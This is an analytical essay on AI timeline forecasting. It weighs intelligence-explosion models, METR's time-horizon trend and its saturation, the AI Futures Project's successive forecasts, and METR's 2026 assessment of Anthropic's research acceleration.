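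Ord doubts that anyone could bring the time per round close to zero. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into a year, and each adds a limited amount. He therefore expects that an intelligence explosion would most likely outpace exponential growth without reaching infinity at a particular date. This matters little for early estimates, because transformative AI requires only a finite improvement. If *r* is well above 1, a delay of a few months per round adds months rather than decades.

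Ord also points out that equations of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. *S* measures how much work the same chips can do, which avoids having to put intelligence on a numerical scale. That is difficult because the apparent shape of progress depends on the scale chosen. For example, the progress of chess programs is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI could also use its research to become more intelligent, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

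### How much progress fits into a year

Software can't improve forever on the same chips, but a higher limit allows far more progress in only a little more time. In the example with *r* at 1.5, five doublings take 6.6 months, ten take 8.7 and twenty take 9.6.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated such growth for Forethought, drawing random values for the speed-up at full automation, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. Both figures are careful judgements, since the inputs were partly guesswork. They apply only after full automation, so an estimate of the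 chance that transformative AI arrives early also has to include the chance that full automation comes early.

### The strength of the loop today

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so a doubling of software raises research effort by less than it would after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate by how much. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow connects an input to an output. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along its arrows. In the basic model, if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, algorithmic progress accelerates even without growth in human labour or computing power.

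The basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, which the paper calls the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The condition can be rearranged as

*r* × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

This is the same condition as *r* × *e* > 1, but the paper splits *e* into two parts that people can try to measure separately.

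The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The group estimates that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort, so a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

The group checked this against experience by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.56 and need to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. The group thinks the fourfold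 figure is very likely too high, in which case the loop is weaker still.

I would not lean hard on this result in either direction, and three changes to the calculation show why.

The 9% is an average over the whole period. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero, it would have reached 17% by the end, which is above the threshold. The required gain also depends on *r*. At 2.1, the highest value in the table of estimates, it falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% average. But making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs chips. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

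Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They don't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

Acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but can't improve the other, overall efficiency only about doubles. AI might also improve much faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimizing code, than at most other work. That could be an intelligence explosion by some measures without producing transformative AI.

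On the other hand, the basic model leaves out the loops in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. In the paper's extended model, a core loop with a strength of 0.6 would be enough to cross the threshold if these economic loops added more than 0.4. The group hasn't estimated the strength of the economic loops and expects them to work more slowly than the core loop.

### Naam's estimate

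In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates this with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own example requires the loop to be only 1.8 times as strong.

We can reproduce Naam's range from another calculation in their paper. That calculation estimates the effect of AI capability on research effort by multiplying two numbers: the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, and a measure of how much more useful an AI researcher becomes as its capability rises, compared with running more copies. Older research puts the second number between 0.15 and 0.3.

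If AI researchers account for 10% of R&D spending, the loop strength is about 0.1 (0.1 × 0.15 × 6.5, where 6.5 is the paper's figure for the effect of algorithms on capability). Using 0.3 instead of 0.15 gives about 0.2. With *r* at 1, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The 10% is an assumption because AI companies don't publish the share, and other inputs could produce the same range.

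Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the current pace. If he is right, AI research may need help from better AI to avoid slowing down, which would leave less of that help to speed it up.

One objection to this calculation is that the share of spending on AI researchers can change quickly. If it rose from 10% to 50%, the loop strength would rise to between 0.5 and 1.0. At 100%, it would be between 1.0 and 2.0. Growth could therefore become self-sustaining after full automation even though the loop is weak now, unless experiments continue to take a large part of the budget. A higher value of *r* would also bring the loop closer to self-sustaining growth.

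Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens the part of his case that rests on steady progress, but a company can speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, called himself agnostic because the argument depends on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice because he expects AI to become superhuman at most things even without an explosion.

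### Burtsev's crossing times

The factor that Burtsev worked out for AI research, which has to be above 1 for gains to grow from one system to the next, sets a similar condition. His model adds a delay between rounds and a limit to what current methods can achieve. He calls the factor a reproduction number and writes it as

*χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is the effect of better AI on later research, *χ* is the fraction of that effect that reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly progress gets harder. The formula doesn't include the basic speed of research, so a company that doubles its budget may progress faster without getting any closer to the threshold.

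Burtsev then simulates four strengths of feedback. He places AGI halfway between present capability and the limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to match a survey's median date of 2050. He describes the time scale and the feedback values as illustrative. The starting numbers in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | *a* | Reproduction number at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
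|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the two fastest scenarios, AI research is already above the threshold at the start, so they show what happens if we have crossed it without noticing, not how soon we might cross it. In the third scenario, the number rises above 1 for a while and falls back well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than without feedback. In the smooth scenario, which never reaches the threshold, feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

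The 4.5-year figure depends on the assumption that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, so it is not an early estimate. If AGI would take 12 years without feedback, all the times in the table would fall by roughly half. The order of the scenarios would stay the same, but a forecaster would need other evidence to estimate the basic speed of progress.

### Which quantities move the early date

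As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that full automation of AI research is equally likely to take any whole number of years from 1 to 10. Suppose also that transformative AI then needs ten more doublings of software, that the first doubling takes two months, and that *r* is equally likely to be 0.7, 1 or 1.5. Under these assumptions, the 10% date is 2.7 years away. The table shows how that date moves if we change one assumption at a time.

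| Change | 10% date, in years | Evidence on this quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | |
| *r* is 1, 1.5 or 3 | 2.4 | Indirect estimates on both sides of 1 |
| *r* is 0.5, 0.7 or 1 | 4.7 | The same |
| Three doublings are enough | 1.7 | No measurement |
| The first doubling takes six months | 5.2 | No measurement under full automation |
| Each new model takes six months to train | 4.0 | Companies know present training times but not future ones |
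| Full automation is twice as near | 2.2 | Indirect, from trends and company data |
| Full automation takes at least three years | 4.7 | The same |

Higher returns to research make the date only slightly earlier, because the fastest cases already take less than a year after full automation. Lower returns delay it by two years. The case for an early date therefore requires some chance that *r* isn't far below 1, but doesn't require *r* to be far above 1. The date becomes a year earlier if transformative AI needs only three doublings, though nobody has direct evidence of how many it needs.

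The best-measured quantities affect the date only indirectly. Researchers have estimated how capability rises with training computation across many models, and they have several conflicting estimates of algorithmic progress. They know much less about how far labour can replace experiments or how much each gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers. If AI companies published that share every year, outsiders could see whether the self-improvement loop was getting stronger before full automation arrived.

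## Extending measured trends to a threshold

Most growth models start on the day AI takes over AI research, so forecasters need another way to estimate when that day will come. They usually extend a trend measured over several years to see when it reaches the level at which AI could do the research alone. They most often use METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

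METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's probability of success on a task of any length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

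A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

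*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the odds of success fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, therefore required tasks about 5.5 times shorter. If the same relationship holds for even shorter tasks, GPT-5's horizon was under four minutes at 95% reliability and about half a minute at 99%.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main problem with generative AI has been its reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, so horizons at higher reliability should too. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If METR is right about the trend, requiring more reliability delays the date a threshold is reached without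 changing the rate of progress. If horizons double every four months from GPT-5's level, the 80% horizon of new models would reach GPT-5's 50% horizon after ten months, and the 99% horizon would reach it after nearly three years.

### Competing doubling times

In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), for which it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In this version, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Many forecasters use a doubling time of about four months, which is between the two estimates.

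Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8 and an 89-day one by 17. Which doubling time to use depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new version, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which companies were expanding from a small share of their computing power. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total. The main evidence against this view is that the models METR tested in early 2026 stayed on the fast trend, though two years of data can't show how long that trend will continue.

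A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

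This strengthens the evidence that progress has sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the best horizon at 4 minutes in March 2023 and 40 minutes in December 2024. That tenfold increase, mostly across the easy stretch, took 21 months. The next increase, 18-fold to 12 hours, took only 14 months, even though it was entirely on the harder stretch.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the doubling time very little. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which shifts a forecast by about five months if the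 doubling time is four months. The analysis couldn't check whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and recent progress would look slower than it was.

### Why the task suite ran out

To find where the success curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. David Rein of METR warned readers to take this uncertainty seriously.

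In a progress report that month, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed them. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or only about six weeks of progress, but had changed those of older models less. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

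Marcus dismissed worries that Mythos Preview had broken the chart as a distraction, because the task suite could still measure much longer horizons at 80% success. He was right that the 80% horizon is easier to measure, since it falls at a few hours and METR has more tasks of that length than longer ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's next assessment of public models on 20 November. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs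 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An Automated Coder might not need this kind of judgement if people choose its projects, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would.

### Turning a horizon into a date

In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate how long the horizon will take to reach a threshold, we multiply the number of doublings needed, log₂(threshold ÷ 3.1 hours), by the doubling time. The thresholds below are a working month, a working year and three working years.

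| Threshold for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 5.7 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 2,000 hours | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 6,000 hours | 10.9 | January 2029 | End of 2029 | September 2032 |

METR fitted the 89-day doubling time to 50% horizons, so using it here assumes that 80% horizons grow equally fast. The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview nine months later. That is a doubling about every three months, which fits the assumption, but the comparison uses only two models, which METR measured on different versions of its suite. The starting point matters less than the growth rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing four hours for Mythos Preview,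 and starting from four hours would make the dates in the four-month column about six weeks earlier.

To get an early estimate from the table, a forecaster has to assign a probability to each cell. Someone who thought all nine equally likely would give October 2027 about an 11% chance and have a median of June 2029. These are dates for reaching the threshold, so an estimate for transformative AI has to add the time between the two.

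The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 80% horizon then reaches 167 hours in November 2027, 2,000 hours in June 2028 and 6,000 hours two months later. It would become infinite in September 2029, before the constant four-month trend reached 6,000 hours. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the three dates are October 2028, February 2031 and June 2032. The choice among these thresholds therefore moves the date by about nine months if growth is accelerating, but by more than three and a half years if it is slowing down.

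Measurements so far don't show which curve is right. After 16 months, the accelerating curve is only 1.8 times as high as the constant one, while the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 alone was 13 times the lower end. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These findings are a good reason to use the exponential for the next few doublings, but weak evidence that it will still hold at the tenth.

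*AI 2027* used a curve that grew faster than an exponential. After tdo posted the GPT-5 results, another reader pointed out that the curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. The reader doubted that any model would close the gap that year, and none did. But Mythos Preview came close to four hours in May 2026, so the actual horizon was only about half a year behind the curve.

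### How many hours are enough?

Nobody has measured how long an AI's time horizon must be before it can replace a company's programmers. METR doesn't have a suite of year-long tasks, and to time each one it would have to pay people to work on it for a year. It also can't build long tasks by joining short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because each can be solved separately.

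One argument for a low threshold is that most programming can be divided into pieces that take a month or less, which other AI systems could assign and check. Someone who favours a high threshold can reply that the difficult part of a large project is making the pieces fit together over years. Both claims are about how software companies work, so we couldn't decide between them by fitting METR's data better.

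The people METR hires are also new to the task. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the code. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as large as tenfold. A task that takes an experienced employee 200 hours might then count as 2,000 hours on METR's scale, so forecasters may have to set the threshold higher than the experienced employee's time.

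### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model ties progress to effective compute, which drives it, instead of extrapolating over calendar time. As a simplified example, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, so each tenfold increase brings three doublings. Reaching a required horizon of 2,000 hours, 9.3 doublings beyond Mythos Preview's, would then take about 1,300 times as much effective compute as Mythos Preview.

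The model then simulates how long companies would take to reach the Automated Coder milestone, given trends in chips, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research. The date moves later if growth in computing power slows and earlier if AI speeds up research, so it can fall before the date from a simple extrapolation. For the period after that milestone, the model simulates the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue and which experiments to run.

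The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may require several. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people strongly disagree about the size of this effect, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

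For that reason, the August update added two other ways of setting the requirement. Its preferred one is based on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the update extends the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects the result.

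| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.1 | October 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The estimated date depends much more on present uplift than on the final value. This is an advantage over using time horizons, because companies could measure present uplift with better experiments, but nobody can yet test what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

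The doubling time also comes partly from judgement. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. This was lengthened to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Growth would look too fast if employees became more enthusiastic between the surveys, though exaggerating by the same proportion each time would have little effect on the rate.

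The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method extends this relationship and relies on a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

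All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same three people chose all the inputs and all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute. The authors also admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates.

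### From AI 2027 to the dates of August 2026

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, as *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The group's timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

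A reader in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that a scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will usually end too early, because delays are often short but occasionally very long. Suppose progress has ten stages, and the wait for each follows an exponential distribution with an average of one month. A scenario that used the most likely wait for each stage, which is close to zero, would finish almost immediately, even though the most likely total is nine months.

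The AI Futures Model of December 2025 gave later dates, mostly because of corrections to the modelling. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, reported that the end of the world was coming later than expected, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Two further revisions moved the dates earlier again.

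| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | New data | Changed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Little | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Three newly tested models and METR's enlarged task suite | A lower horizon requirement for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Staff surveys, revenue and early results on research taste | Two new anchors, and time to train each new model |

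In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lowered its estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Some of the change came from new models, and some from METR's new suite and a closer look at old results. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant from Mythos Preview's horizon onward, cutting it from 5.5 to 4 months brings the three-year threshold forward 16 months, and lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward another six, so the shorter doubling time had the larger effect. The update lists no lower requirement for Lifland, but his median also moved by at least a year and a half.

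The causes of the August changes are harder to separate because the method and the data changed together. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with the group, thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The table gives the full August forecasts for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
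|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians span more than two years, but the 10% dates are only five months apart. The forecasters largely agree about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive if progress goes smoothly, and mostly disagree about what happens if it runs into trouble. Lifland's 10% date has also barely changed. It was mid-2027 in December 2025 and June 2027 in August 2026, even though his median moved earlier by about two years. A planner relying on his 10% date would have had no reason to change plans over that period.

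### The forecasts of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues based their figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration on METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about 1.7. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3-fold, which by the same calculation implies that AI contributed only about a 1.2-fold acceleration.

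In the November update, every forecaster expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had a median of around the end of 2028. The forecasters compared several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
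| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations of research taste, reported uplift and automation levels don't account for automation speeding up progress further, so their dates could be too late. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate their uplift. Several of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so if that data is misleading, their dates will be wrong in the same direction.

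The February 2027 date comes from simulations that combined METR's new estimate of the speed-up with the model's old assumptions. Those assumptions made such a speed-up very unlikely, so the simulated histories that match the estimate are unusual. In a typical one, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research support this, finding Claude Opus 5 equal to expert humans on research questions with checkable answers. However, METR's staff rejected every evaluation AI had designed, which is evidence against AI having that level of research taste. If good judgement on checkable questions doesn't carry over to open-ended research, February 2027 is too early. An investigation into why the model missed the speed-up reached no strong conclusions, so the same error could still affect its later predictions.

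The forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Even at 35%, the date by which that chance reaches 10% must fall before the end of 2027, and probably well before. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought forecasters should have made much of the change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. If he is right, the sudden shift in November happened partly because forecasters had been slow to accept evidence they already had.

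### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the results. Lee points out that at work, tasks depend on one another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the work is good. METR accepts this limitation and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

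Horizons also vary widely between kinds of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a 50% horizon about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. The same AI's horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies.

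Naam thinks the gap at AI companies is much larger. He compared 80% horizons on companies' own research tasks with those implied by the benchmark trend and found the benchmark figures more than 30 times longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Naam doesn't blame METR or the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, and he acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

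METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons that started at different levels. If the gap between the benchmark and real tasks stays the same size, it only delays the date. A factor of 30 is about five doublings, so an AI on the four-month trend would reach any threshold on real tasks about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark, which would move June 2029 to early 2031. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam argues from OpenAI's data for June to October, horizons on real work double more slowly than on the benchmark, and the benchmark trend can't be used to estimate the date. Redwood Research sees no rapid growth in the gap.

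The AI Futures Project has partly accepted the objection. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. By August, the project gave the most weight to coding uplift, which measures how much AI helps with real work but relies heavily on employees' self-reports.

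## Measurements inside AI companies

Employees' guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence, but outsiders rarely get better evidence because AI companies keep most of their research data secret. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is an exception, because it is based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data in autumn 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also published their own measurements, some of which are much less dramatic.

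### How METR studied Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any obstacle would soon slow that progress.

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, staff numbers, the computing power used in each part of training, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests. Two of its researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback throughout, so METR depended heavily on the company it was assessing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group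 says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

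Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. In a passage published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The main evidence left in the public version comes from AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

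METR's overall estimate also draws on the evidence it couldn't publish. METR estimates that the rate in October 2026 is about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a correct answer.

The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Without them, the data could still be explained by a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a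 la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. People who rely on public models may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. But these checks don't rule out a different explanation. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If we allow for the jump, the scores since October 2025 have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

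Ord's jump would have to account for roughly half a year of progress, because a year at 1.9 times the old rate brings 1.9 years of progress at that old rate, and a year at 1.4 times brings 1.4. A jump of that size is plausible for an unusually large training run. For someone estimating an early date, both readings imply the same current capability for Anthropic's models but lead to different forecasts for next year. On Ord's reading, the company would make 1.4 years of progress next year unless it carried out another such run.

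Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. That is a reasonable answer, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. Anthropic may partly have been catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a company can copy what has worked elsewhere. METR says it could have overestimated the acceleration, for example if Anthropic's growth rate was unusually low between 2023 and 2025. If that rate was 20% below the company's normal rate, a measured doubling is really a 1.6-fold increase. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tuned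 its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The index could also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR therefore lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

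### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing every year before October 2025, so steady growth was part of the old rate. Something else must have started to grow faster or become more useful.

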